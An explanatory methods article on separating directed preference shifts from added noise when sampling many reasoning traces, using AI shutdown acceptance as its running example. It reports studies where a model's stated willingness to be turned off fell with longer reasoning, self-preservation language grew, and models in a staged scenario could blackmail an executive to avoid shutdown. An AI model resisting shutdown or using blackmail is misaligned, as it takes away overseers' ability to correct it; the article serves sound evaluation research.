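# Telling a directed preference shift from added variance by sampling many reasoning traces

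## What is the difference between a preference shift and added variance?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. If it is asked the same question a hundred times, its answers will usually vary. If it is asked a hundred more times and reasons for longer, the answers may move, on the whole, toward one option, which is a preference shift, or spread more widely around the same centre, which is added variance. These changes have different causes, and a single answer is not enough to distinguish them.

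The problem is worst for questions about what a model prefers, such as whether it would accept being shut down, because these have no answer key. Researchers can mark a maths answer to see whether longer reasoning made it better or worse, but for preferences they must rely mostly on the pattern of answers over many runs.

### From prompt to answer

The model receives a prompt containing the question and any instructions, then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Everything it writes before the final answer is the reasoning trace. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for a trace. OpenAI hides the raw trace and offers a summary, so outsiders who study its models often have little more than the final answers and a token count.

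Runs differ because the software draws each token at random, according to probabilities the model computes. An early draw affects everything after it, since the model continues from the text already there. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, repeated runs on a provider's servers can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to server load. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change the output.

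So a model has no single trace for a question. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, build their whole method on this point: a prompt defines a distribution over possible traces, and any one trace is a draw from it. The formal definitions that Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, give lead to a simple expression for the probability of a final answer *a* to a question *q*:

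P(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(a | q, c), summed over all possible traces c.

The probability of answer *a* is the probability of each trace times the probability of *a* once the model has written that trace, summed over all possible traces. There are far too many traces to list, so researchers run the model many times and estimate the sum as the share of runs that end in *a*. The shares for all the answers make up the answer distribution for one item (one question in a fixed wording) at one reasoning budget.

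The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning someone requests or allows. It may be a ceiling in tokens, an effort level such as "low" or "high", or a length the researcher forces. *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the token budget as a target rather than a strict cap, and Anthropic's newer models take an effort level instead. The number of tokens a run actually uses, its realised tokens, can differ greatly from the request. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average at every ceiling tested from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

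A model's answers can vary between runs even when nothing has changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each of 40 set-ups of two small open models the same 180 questions about self-interest twice. An answer counted as aligned if the model declined resources or influence beyond what its task needed. The share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two passes. Another model scored the answers, and it accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons. Most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness.

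### An invented example

Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate how it would regard being shut down at the end of a project, from 1 (would accept it without reservation) to 7 (would strongly prefer to keep running). The researcher samples 100 traces at a low budget and 100 at a high budget. At the low budget, the mean answer is 4.0 and the standard deviation (SD, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean) is 1.0. The table gives the low-budget counts and three possible high-budget results. All the numbers are made up.

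| Number of traces ending in each answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 0 | 6 | 26 | 36 | 26 | 6 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| High budget, directed shift | 0 | 0 | 6 | 26 | 36 | 26 | 6 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| High budget, added dispersion | 10 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| High budget, split | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

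A directed shift is a systematic move of the answer distribution toward one option or one end of a scale. Here the whole distribution has moved up by one point, and the answers are no more scattered than before. A single high-budget trace would not reliably reveal this shift. The most likely high-budget answer is 5, but 32 of the 100 low-budget traces also gave 5 or more, and 32 of the high-budget traces gave 4 or less. Comparing one trace from each budget would show a rise about 64% of the time and a fall about 15% of the time. If the budget made no difference, the same comparison would still show a rise about 36% of the time.

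Dispersion is how widely the answers scatter across repeated runs, whatever their centre. In the added-dispersion result, the mean stays at 4.0, while 24 traces end at 6 or 7 and another 24 at 1 or 2. Using the same model, prompt and budget, one researcher might draw a 7 and report that longer reasoning makes the model more attached to its own operation, while another might draw a 1 and report that it makes the model more accepting.

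The split result is more misleading. Any one trace looks decisive because it settles firmly on 2 or 6, with equal probability. No trace settles on the mean of 4.0, and the SD of 2.0 barely distinguishes the split from the dispersed result, whose SD is 1.8. Only the counts show that the traces settled on opposite answers, which is a good reason to publish them.

### Random walks and plain scatter

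Variance can increase in more than one way. The model's preference may stay steady throughout the trace, with noise entering only at the end, when the model turns that preference into a number. This noise has no reason to grow with the length of the trace. Or the preference itself may wander as the model writes. If it follows a random walk, whose steps average zero, its spread grows with each step while its expected value stays the same.

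Suppose every trace for the invented item starts with a leaning of 4, and each paragraph moves the leaning up or down by half a point on a coin toss. The moves cancel on average, so the expected leaning stays at 4, but they rarely cancel exactly in any one trace. Ignoring rounding and the ends of the scale, the SD across traces after *n* paragraphs is 0.5 × √n, which is 1.0 after 4 paragraphs and 1.8 after 13. The extra length alone is enough to raise the SD from its low-budget value to that of the dispersed result, even if no paragraph contains a reason.

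*Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) contains a short proof of the general point. If the expected value after the next step equals the current value, the variance after that step is the old variance plus the average variance the step adds. This added variance cannot be negative, so the total never falls. The proof concerns errors on questions about tables, but the argument does not depend on the subject. The proof assumes, but does not show, that the changes from step to step in real traces average zero.

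Steps need not average zero. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) track the probability that a model's current answer to a maths problem is correct as the trace proceeds. They split each change in that probability into an expected part, which they call drift, and a surprise that averages zero. Their results are about correctness, but the same split works for a leaning on a preference scale, where a random walk is the case with no drift at any step.

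A real answer distribution can easily shift and widen at the same time. If the coin-toss walk also drifts upward by one ninth of a point per paragraph, the nine extra paragraphs raise the mean by 1.0, while the SD still grows from 1.0 to 1.8. For the mean to rise without the distribution widening, as in the directed-shift result, something has to limit the spread of the traces as they lengthen, for example an argument that leads them to similar answers regardless of where they stood before.

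Even a random walk can produce the split. If each trace stops as soon as its leaning reaches 2 or 6, half the traces will stop at each value, after sixteen paragraphs on average. All of them will end on a firm answer, although nothing favoured either side. A split therefore doesn't prove that the model has found two good opposing arguments.

Final answers at one budget are not enough to identify which of these processes produced them. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that the endpoint of a trace does not determine the path to it, and in maths and science tasks they found traces that reached the same endpoint by quite different paths. Distinguishing a walk from plain scatter therefore requires measurements at several points along the trace.

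### What a directed shift implies

The distinction matters for interpreting results like one in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025), where Claude Sonnet 4's stated willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% of responses as its reasoning grew longer. That yes-or-no percentage combines shift and scatter in one number. If longer traces only add variance, the model's reasoning drifts somewhere different on each run, and an alarming trace is about as likely as a calm one. But if traces with different openings keep ending up at the same end of the scale, something in the process is repeatable. A natural guess is that longer reasoning regularly reaches a consideration that shorter reasoning misses, such as that a shutdown would leave a user's work unfinished. The two cases also call for different responses, because averaging over more runs reduces noise but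 does not remove a shift.

A repeatable shift can come from a habit of wording rather than a new consideration. Human writing about endings tends to turn sombre as it goes on, and a model trained on it may do the same whenever it writes at length about its own shutdown. The final number would then follow the tone, without any new thought in the trace. So a directed shift is necessary but not sufficient evidence that longer reasoning regularly reaches a new consideration favouring one side.

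Some evidence supports this worry. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* compares Claude Sonnet 4's responses at budgets of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens. Responses at both budgets expressed a preference for continued operation, but those at the larger budget contained more emotional language and elaborate self-reflection. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports more self-preservation language under extended prompts in 10 of 12 models, and attributes it to the weight of human writing about survival. That attribution is an interpretation, and the counts are also consistent with other explanations.

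In a more direct test, Macar and colleagues took traces from four models in a staged scenario where an AI system facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. They removed sentences in which the model asserted the importance of its own survival, and resampled until nothing similar reappeared. The distribution of outcomes hardly changed. They call the finding suggestive, not definitive, but it does mean talk of survival in a trace is weak evidence that concern for survival drove the decision.

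The same researchers show that the cause of a shift can be missing from the trace. They asked a model multiple-choice knowledge questions 100 times each with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, and picked 40 questions on which the model chose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they took a trace that never mentioned the hint and pasted growing portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The share of runs ending in the hinted answer rose gradually as the pasted portion grew. This shift is directed, but it is not a preference shift, because the questions have correct answers.

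Reasoning may also have effects that don't depend on its content. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a twin trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the first model's share of aligned answers on self-interest questions was 23 points lower than the twin's. After 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning, the gap was 5 points. After 256 tokens of repeated dots, or of one repeated stock sentence, it was 15. Filler thus seems to have produced nearly half the reduction that reasoning did, even when it was only dots. The evidence is thin, because Kaplan added the comparison after seeing the data, and filler differed reliably from no reasoning in only one of four cases.

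A more mundane possibility is that the budget setting acts as an instruction. Anthropic notes that on models that take a token budget, the budget value becomes part of the prompt. Raising the budget on those models therefore also changes the prompt, which could cause a small, repeatable shift.

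## Why can one yes-or-no question not tell them apart?

A yes-or-no question gives less information than the seven-point scale in the shutdown example, where the mean and the standard deviation could move separately. With only two possible answers, the mean determines the variance. If each "accept" counts as 1 and each "decline" as 0, and *p* is the probability that a run ends in "accept", then the mean is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

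Suppose a model accepts shutdown in 84% of runs at a low reasoning budget and 69% at a high one. The variance rises from 0.13 to 0.21, but this isn't evidence of added noise, because the variance depends only on the acceptance rate, *p*, and would rise by the same amount whatever made *p* fall. A fall from 84% to 16% would leave the variance unchanged, even though most of the answers had reversed. Running more traces measures *p* more precisely but doesn't provide a second, independent measurement that could separate a preference shift from added noise.

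### One percentage, two unknowns

To work out what could have caused the fall, a researcher needs some model of how a preference turns into an answer. The usual one assumes that every run ends with a hidden leaning, positive if it favours accepting and negative if it favours declining. The average leaning, μ, is the latent preference strength. Individual runs scatter around it with standard deviation σ, which is the noise. The language model accepts whenever the leaning on that run is above zero. If the leanings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

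P(accept) = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%. Halving the preference to 0.5 gives Φ(0.5), or 69%. Keeping μ at 1 and doubling the noise to 2 also gives Φ(0.5). Both changes give exactly the same acceptance rate, so even a million traces would not tell them apart. If μ rises to 1.5 while σ triples to 3, the result is again 69%, so the model accepts less often than it did at first even though its average leaning toward accepting has grown.

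Longer reasoning could also reduce noise. A rise from 69% to 84% might mean that the model now favours accepting more strongly, or that its preference is unchanged and its traces reflect it more consistently.

Researchers can control the noise directly when a model answers with a single token and no reasoning trace. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investments this way. The model computes a raw score for each option, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice in which the scores are utilities and the temperature sets the size of the noise. (The noise has a slightly different shape from the bell curve, so the percentages differ a little.) Doubling the temperature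 would lower an option's probability from 84% to 70% without changing the scores. When a trace comes before the answer, σ also includes the variation between traces, which no setting controls directly.

A random walk also enters the formula through the variance. In the earlier coin-toss walk, each half-point step adds 0.25 to the variance. If the leaning starts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, twelve paragraphs raise the variance from 1 to 4. The share that accepts is then about Φ(1/√4) = 69%, with no drift. A steady drift of −0.04 per paragraph, with no added spread, would give about the same share. After sixty paragraphs of the random walk, the share is 60%, and it continues to fall toward 50% as the model writes more.

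### The 50% line

Adding symmetric noise can pull the share of "accept" runs toward 50% but not past it. If μ is positive, more than half of the runs will end in "accept", however large σ becomes. So if a single item falls from 84% to 40%, and the sample is large enough to trust the 40%, added symmetric noise can't fully explain the drop.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that choices reveal nothing about preferences unless the analyst assumes something about the shape of the noise, and that a convenient enough assumption can make the choices fit any preference. If the noise is symmetric, an option chosen more than 50% of the time is the preferred one, but without symmetry the majority choice can be the less preferred one.

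For example, a model might start each reasoning trace with a leaning of 1 toward accepting. In 60% of traces it comes across a mild objection that subtracts 2, and in the other 40% it comes across a powerful argument for accepting that adds 3. These changes average zero, so the mean leaning is still 1, but 60% of the traces now end at −1 and decline. Whether that counts as a preference shift depends on whether "preference" means the average leaning or the answer that most traces reach, and a yes-or-no question measures only the latter.

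Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to get around the problem. People tend to decide faster when they prefer one option strongly, so the speed of a choice helps indicate how strong the hidden preference is. They prove that if, at every moment after the question, the first option has received at least as many choices as the second, then the average preference can't favour the second option, whatever shape the noise has. For a language model, the obvious stand-in for response time is the number of tokens it actually generates. The proof would apply only if traces are reliably shorter when the preference is stronger, and it would be useless in an experiment that forces every trace to the same length.

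Duller things can push a share across 50% too. A run may lapse, meaning that the answer has nothing to do with the leaning. If a fraction λ of runs lapse, and a fraction *b* of those lapses come out as "accept", then

P(accept) = (1 − λ) × Φ(μ/σ) + λ × *b*.

Lapses act like ordinary noise when they fall evenly on both answers, but not when they all fall on "decline". If the model gives the other answer 55% of the time, such lapses in only about 9% of traces would bring that down to 50%.

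Software that reads the answers can create lapses of this kind. A long trace may reach its token limit before the model has answered, and a script may count the missing answer as "decline". If that happened to 18% of the high-budget traces, the measured rate would fall from 84% to 69% even if the model's leaning and noise stayed the same. Long traces are more likely to reach the limit, so the error would look like an effect of reasoning. The fix is to count missing answers separately and publish the count.

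Position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list, adds a constant to the model's leaning. If "decline" is listed first and longer traces strengthen the bias toward the first option, the share of "decline" answers can cross 50% even though the model's preference has not changed.

The line also moves when there are more than two options, because extra noise pulls every share toward an equal split, which is 25% for four options. If one option is chosen in 70% of runs and the other three in 10% each, doubling the noise cuts the favourite's share to 47% under the scoring rule that Buchanan and Foster describe. It is still the favourite, because noise that affects all the options equally cannot change their order.

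The rule holds for single items, but published percentages often pool several. If a model accepts four items 69% of the time each and almost never accepts a fifth, the average is 55%. Doubling the noise lowers the four to 60% and raises the fifth to 7%, so the average falls to 49%, crossing 50% even though no single item does. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Claude Sonnet 4's stated willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. If that figure pools questions with different starting points, the crossing alone does not rule out noise.

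### Asking on both sides of indifference

A second question about the same preference can separate a directed shift from added variance if the model initially leans the other way on it. Suppose the first item describes a shutdown that would destroy one hour of a user's work, and the model accepts the shutdown in 84% of runs. In the mirror item, the shutdown would destroy three hours of work, and the model accepts in 16% of runs. In the latent model, these leanings are +1 and −1.

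At the high budget the first item falls to 69%. If the noise has doubled, the mirror item should rise to Φ(−0.5), or 31%, because noise pulls both items toward 50%. If instead the leaning has moved by −0.5 on both items, the mirror item should fall to Φ(−1.5), or 7%. Both explanations predict 69% on the first item, so no number of samples from that item could separate them. Their predictions for the mirror item differ by 24 points, so a few dozen traces will usually tell them apart.

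Real results may well fall in between, and those cases are easy to misread. Suppose the first item falls to 69% and the mirror item stays at 16%. If both items share the same shift and the same noise, the only solution is that the leaning moved by −0.33 and the noise grew by a third. The two changes cancelled on the mirror item, so its unchanged percentage doesn't mean that longer reasoning affected only the first item.

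That calculation has two measurements and two unknowns, so it always fits, even when its assumptions are wrong. In particular, it assumes that longer reasoning moves both leanings by the same amount. That assumption fails if the model thinks of a new argument that applies only when three hours of work are at stake, because the argument affects only one of the two mirrored items.

Swapping the labels does not produce a mirror item. If option A was "accept" and option B was "decline", a model that picked A 84% of the time will pick it 16% of the time after the swap. Although 16% looks like the number the researcher wanted, the model is still choosing between the same two outcomes with the same leaning. After the change of budget, it will pick A 31% of the time under either explanation, which is 100% minus the original 69%. Rewording the question from "would you accept?" to "would you object?"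 has the same defect.

Presenting each pair in both orders is still worthwhile because it removes position bias, which Buchanan and Foster treat as a constant added to the gap between two options' scores. They also found that moving an option to another position can change how strongly a model favours it. A good design swaps the order within every item and includes items on both sides of 50%.

Several experiments on people, run without the second half of that design, had found that those with lower scores on cognitive tests are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that such people simply answer more randomly, and that the questions made the randomness look like caution.

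Andersson and colleagues tested this on a random sample of Danish adults. In the working-paper version, they describe a list of ten choices between a cautious lottery and a risky one, each settled by a coin toss. The cautious lottery always paid either 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The risky one paid either 5 crowns or a larger amount, which rose from 60 crowns in the first choice to 220 in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings would choose the cautious lottery twice and the risky one eight times.

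If that person answers at random with probability *e* in each row, the random answers remove an average of *e*/2 cautious choices in each of the first two rows and add *e*/2 in each of the other eight. The expected number of cautious choices rises from 2 to 2 + 3*e* because there are more rows where a random answer can add a cautious choice than rows where it can remove one. The second list had different payoffs, and the same person would choose the cautious lottery in five of its ten rows, so the effects of random answers would cancel. A moderately cautious person would choose it in more than five rows of that list, so random answers would make them look bolder.

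If low scorers are more cautious by taste, they should look cautious on both lists. If they are noisier, they should look cautious on the first list and bold on the second. The data showed the second pattern. Among the 905 people who took part in both experiments and did not give the same answer throughout, the correlation between test score and number of cautious choices was −0.12 on the first list and +0.08 on the second. These correlations are small, but taste can't easily explain their opposite signs, since the people and the test scores were the same. When the researchers pooled the lists and fitted a model that let noise vary with the score, high scorers were less noisy, and score was not significantly linked to risk aversion.

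The same problem affects questionnaires for language models. If a model initially accepts shutdown on most items, added noise will look like growing resistance, while if it initially declines on most items, the noise will look like growing acceptance. A questionnaire with equal numbers of initially accepted and initially declined items can still mislead if their starting points lie at different distances from 50%. Andersson and colleagues call a balanced design only a partial solution.

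### A graded series of stakes

With more than two items, a researcher can draw a curve by keeping the wording fixed and varying only the stake, which here is the hours of work that the shutdown would destroy. The invented model below has a leaning of 2 minus the number of hours, so it is indifferent at two hours. In all the high-budget rows, the share at one hour falls to 69%.

| Share of runs that accept | 0 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
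|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 98% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| High budget, noise doubled | 84% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| High budget, leaning shifted by −0.5 | 93% | 69% | 31% | 7% | 1% |
| High budget, 18% of runs miscounted as "decline" | 80% | 69% | 41% | 13% | 2% |

A directed shift moves the whole curve sideways without changing its slope, so the point of indifference moves from two hours to one and a half. Added noise flattens the curve but leaves the point of indifference where it was, so the new curve crosses the old one at 50%. Miscounted answers lower the top of the curve most and barely change the bottom. Someone looking only at the mirror item might have mistaken them for a shift, because 13% is below 16%. The item at zero hours reveals the miscounting, because a shift of the size that fits the other end of the curve would barely lower the result at zero hours.

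Symmetric noise can't move the two-hour item because it starts at exactly 50%, so any reliable change there points to a shift or to one of the biases described above. It is the best single item for detecting a shift, although it gives no information about the noise.

Psychologists call curves like this psychometric functions and first drew them for judgements such as which of two lights is brighter. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace their use in economics to a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who offered people bets and treated the ones they accepted about half the time as marking indifference. The further a bet was from that point, the more consistently people accepted or refused it.

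Olschewski and Rieskamp, in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, used the full curve on a very similar problem. Earlier studies had often found that people take more risks when they have to hurry. In the first of two experiments, 43 people chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with 2 seconds. The share of risky choices rose from 36% to 40%. The time pressure could have increased people's preference for risk, or it could have made their choices noisier, which would also move the share toward 50%.

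The gambles varied widely in how attractive the risky option was, so they served as the graded series. Under time pressure, the curve flattened. In the second experiment, with 60 people, the flattening was clear on both sides. People in a hurry took the risky gamble more often when it was a bad deal and less often when it was a good one. A greater taste for risk would have made them take it more often in both cases.

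The researchers then fitted a model with the same structure as Φ(μ/σ), in which a gamble's value depends on its average payout and on how much the payout varies. The estimated noise rose from 0.15 to 0.32 in the first experiment and from 0.26 to 0.36 in the second, where the share of risky choices rose from 34% to 38%. Neither experiment gave credible evidence that the taste for risk had changed. This conclusion held when they replaced the bell curve with two other models of error. A minority of people seemed to switch to simpler rules of thumb when hurried, but allowing for that didn't remove the increase in noise. The experiments covered only certain gambles and time limits, so they don't show that haste never alters a preference.

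The second experiment included a check that designers of language-model questionnaires could copy. In some pairs, one gamble was better than the other whatever a person's attitude to risk, so choosing the worse one was an error. Under pressure, the error rate rose from 3% to 10% when the worse gamble was the riskier one, and from 17% to 22% when it was the safer one. For a language model, the equivalent might be a choice between a shutdown that destroys one hour of work and an otherwise identical shutdown that destroys three. More wrong answers at the high budget would point to noise, even if nobody knew what the model prefers.

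Even a complete curve can't distinguish uniformly weaker preferences from added noise. Halving every leaning μ produces the same flat curve as doubling the noise σ, because both halve μ/σ. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere addressed this problem in 1993 for the choice models used in market research. In those models, the weight on price or quality is a taste multiplied by a scale factor that shrinks as the noise grows. Two groups of shoppers with identical tastes can therefore get different weights, so Swait and Louviere advised allowing for a difference in scale before testing for a difference in taste.

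The ratio of two weights, however, stays the same when their scale changes. Buchanan and Foster rely on this when they vary both the expected return and the risk of investments and estimate how strongly each affects the model's choice. Noise shrinks both effects by the same factor, so dividing one by the other cancels that factor and gives the extra return needed to offset extra risk in the model's choices. The point of indifference on the shutdown curve is also such a ratio. If longer reasoning leaves it at two hours, the trade-off between shutting down and saving work hasn't changed, whether the flatter curve comes from noise or from a general weakening of preferences.

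Ratios are reliable to compare only while the list of options stays the same. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third investment, worse than both others in return and risk, could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. A researcher who adds an "unsure" option only at the high budget would have trouble interpreting the result.

### Comparing many items at once

Many preference questions have no natural scale of stakes. For example, a researcher may have fifty items about shutdown that differ in many ways. The latent model still applies if each item has its own leaning and longer reasoning affects every item in the same way.

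The first step is to turn each percentage back into a value of μ/σ by running Φ in reverse. The result is called a probit: 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes −1. The next step is to plot each item's high-budget probit against its low-budget probit and fit a straight line. If the leaning of every item moves by δ, and the noise goes from σ₁ to σ₂, the line is

high-budget probit = (σ₁/σ₂) × low-budget probit + δ/σ₂.

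The slope is the ratio of the old noise to the new, and the intercept is the shift, measured in units of the new noise. Doubling the noise gives a line through the origin with a slope of 0.5. A shift of −0.5 gives a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. The twelve-paragraph random walk also gives a slope of 0.5, so it looks the same on this plot as noise added at the end. Items that lie further from the line than sampling error allows have probably shifted by different amounts, which breaks the assumption of a common change.

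This method is biased toward the result people are likely to expect. The low-budget probits are estimates from a limited number of traces, so some items will look extreme by luck. When the researcher samples those items again at the high budget, the luck will not repeat, and they will move back toward the middle. This flattens the line, so the slope comes out below 1 and looks like added noise even if the budget had no effect.

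Suppose the true probits have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two thirds of the items have acceptance rates between 31% and 69%. With 20 low-budget traces per item, sampling error accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance in the estimated probits, and the slope will be about 0.74 when it should be 1. That slope would wrongly suggest that longer reasoning had raised the noise by a third. With 100 traces per item, the slope is about 0.93. If the items lean toward accepting on average, the flattened line also has a positive intercept, which looks like a shift toward accepting.

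Splitting each item's low-budget traces into two halves allows a simple correction for sampling error. One fitted line predicts the second half's probits from the first half's, and another predicts the high-budget probits from the same first half. The first line compares the low budget with itself, so only sampling error can push its slope below 1. Dividing the second slope by the first removes the error they share. If the first slope is 0.74, a second slope of 0.74 means the noise is unchanged, and one of 0.37 means it has doubled.

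Items on which every run agrees cause a separate problem because the probit of 0% or 100% is infinite, and dropping these items discards the model's firmest preferences. It is better to fit the latent model directly to the counts from all items and both budgets, without the probit conversion. This fit can include unanimous items, and it gives less weight to percentages based on few traces. Olschewski and Rieskamp took this approach, estimating each person's preference and noise together with the group's averages.

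## How should the amount of reasoning be varied?

Testing how longer reasoning affects a preference requires traces of different lengths. Researchers have five ways to get them, and each changes something besides length. If that other change shifts the answers, researchers can easily mistake the shift for an effect of reasoning.

| Method | What the researcher does | What can change besides length |
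|---|---|---|
| Token ceiling | Requests a maximum number of reasoning tokens | The prompt, on some models, and the number of unfinished answers |
| Effort level | Picks a named setting such as "low" or "high" | Whether the model reasons at all, and anything else the provider ties to the setting |
| Forced answer | Cuts a trace and asks for a decision at once | The model answers from an unfinished argument |
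| "Wait" | Blocks the end of the trace and adds a word that keeps the model writing | The added word invites second thoughts |
| Natural length | Sorts ordinary runs by how long they turned out | The kind of trace, since whatever made it long may also have decided the answer |

### Token ceilings

Raising the limit on reasoning tokens may change little if the model finishes before reaching it. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) measured this in *ReasonLab*, using multiple-choice questions in subjects such as medicine, physics and mathematics. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, average use ranged from 590 tokens for GPT-5.4 to 1,611 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 7 to 20% of the limit. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 342 to 788 tokens per question and increased accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. These results concern correctness, but the same caution applies to preferences. If a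 stated preference stays the same when the limit rises eightfold, the model may not have reasoned much more.

Setting the ceiling to zero does not always stop a model from reasoning either. When Preet and colleagues requested no reasoning, GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on those. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did stop, and switching from no reasoning to the 8,192-token ceiling raised their accuracy by 12.7 and 2.1 points, respectively. For GPT-5.4, turning reasoning on mattered far more than raising the ceiling afterwards, so an experiment should test the two changes separately.

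Token ceilings can also cut off answers, as in the earlier miscounting example. For models with a separate reasoning budget, *ReasonLab* avoids this by adding 4,096 tokens for the answer on top of that budget.

### A worked case: Kraishan's study

Kraishan asked whether more reasoning weakens the biases that psychologists have found in people. The study measured how far an irrelevant detail moves a model's choice, rather than correctness or a stated preference, so its outcome is a measure of directed shift.

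The study used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring (a number in the question pulls estimates toward it), framing (describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes the choice), loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Each scenario had a control version and a version with the biasing detail, and the model picked an option on a 7-point or 11-point scale.

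The study tested seven models from four families. The four reasoning models ran at requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and the three non-reasoning models ran only at 0, which makes 19 combinations of model and ceiling. Each combination was run on 65 prompts: 30 controls, 30 biased versions and 5 anchoring prompts with an added instruction to restate every number before answering. Ten samples per prompt at temperature 1.0 made 12,350 calls in total.

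The bias score for one scenario is

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_T is the mean choice with the biasing detail, μ_C is the mean choice without it, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a move in the direction that people move. If people move up the scale and a model's mean choice rises from 3.0 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale, the score is 1.2/6, or 0.2.

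Kraishan reports both a signed score, s, and its magnitude, |s|, which ignores direction. Random variation in the answers raises |s| even when there is no shift. Suppose the biasing detail has no effect on a model whose answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1. Two means of ten answers will still differ by chance, typically by about 0.36 points, so |s| will average about 0.06. If longer reasoning doubles the standard deviation, |s| will average about 0.12, and the model will look more biased even though the detail still has no effect. The signed score will still average zero, so it is the better measure of a directed shift.

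The requested ceilings had little to do with how much the models actually reasoned:

| Mean reasoning tokens at a requested ceiling of | 0 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

All the calls went through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many providers. For GPT-5.1, the gateway turned each ceiling into an effort level, which explains the flat token counts. A plot of bias against the requested ceiling would show four points for GPT-5.1, although the experiment produced only two amounts of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within its ceilings but never came close to the larger ones. The ceilings did not constrain DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, and at the 1,024-token ceiling, 79% of R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's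 went over.

Kraishan dropped the zero-ceiling runs of R1 and Qwen3 and measured how bias (|s|) changed with each doubling of realised tokens. No model's |s| fell reliably. The slopes for Claude Haiku 4.5 (+0.003 per doubling, p = 0.37), R1 and Qwen3 were not significant. GPT-5.1's |s| rose by 0.008 per doubling (p = 0.018), but its average token counts never exceeded about 225, so this result mostly compares some reasoning with none. A separate comparison of reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts also showed no reliable difference in |s|.

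The signed score fell for two models, by 0.006 per doubling of reasoning tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.010 for GPT-5.1, in both cases away from the human direction. For Claude, going from no reasoning to 620 tokens would lower the score by about 0.055, or a third of a point on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence of a directed shift. It is also little help in judging the effect of long reasoning, because the slope depends mainly on the difference between reasoning and not reasoning. The step from 0 to 437 tokens counts as almost nine doublings, while the step from 437 to 620 counts as half of one.

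The null results for R1 and Qwen3 are even weaker. Changing the ceiling barely changed how much these models reasoned, so most of the variation in length came from the scenarios and from chance. Kraishan limits the conclusion to the range the models produced, up to about 3,400 tokens. Thirty scenarios are also too few to rule out small effects.

The instruction to restate the numbers lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average drop was only 0.015 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Still, changing one line of the prompt may have an effect that extra tokens don't, so budget settings that alter the prompt are a concern.

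### Effort levels

An effort level is harder to interpret than a ceiling because its name doesn't specify a quantity. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that users can't see how much reasoning they receive or whether it contributed to the result. It recommends that providers specify what each level controls, including the token budget and the model's behaviour.

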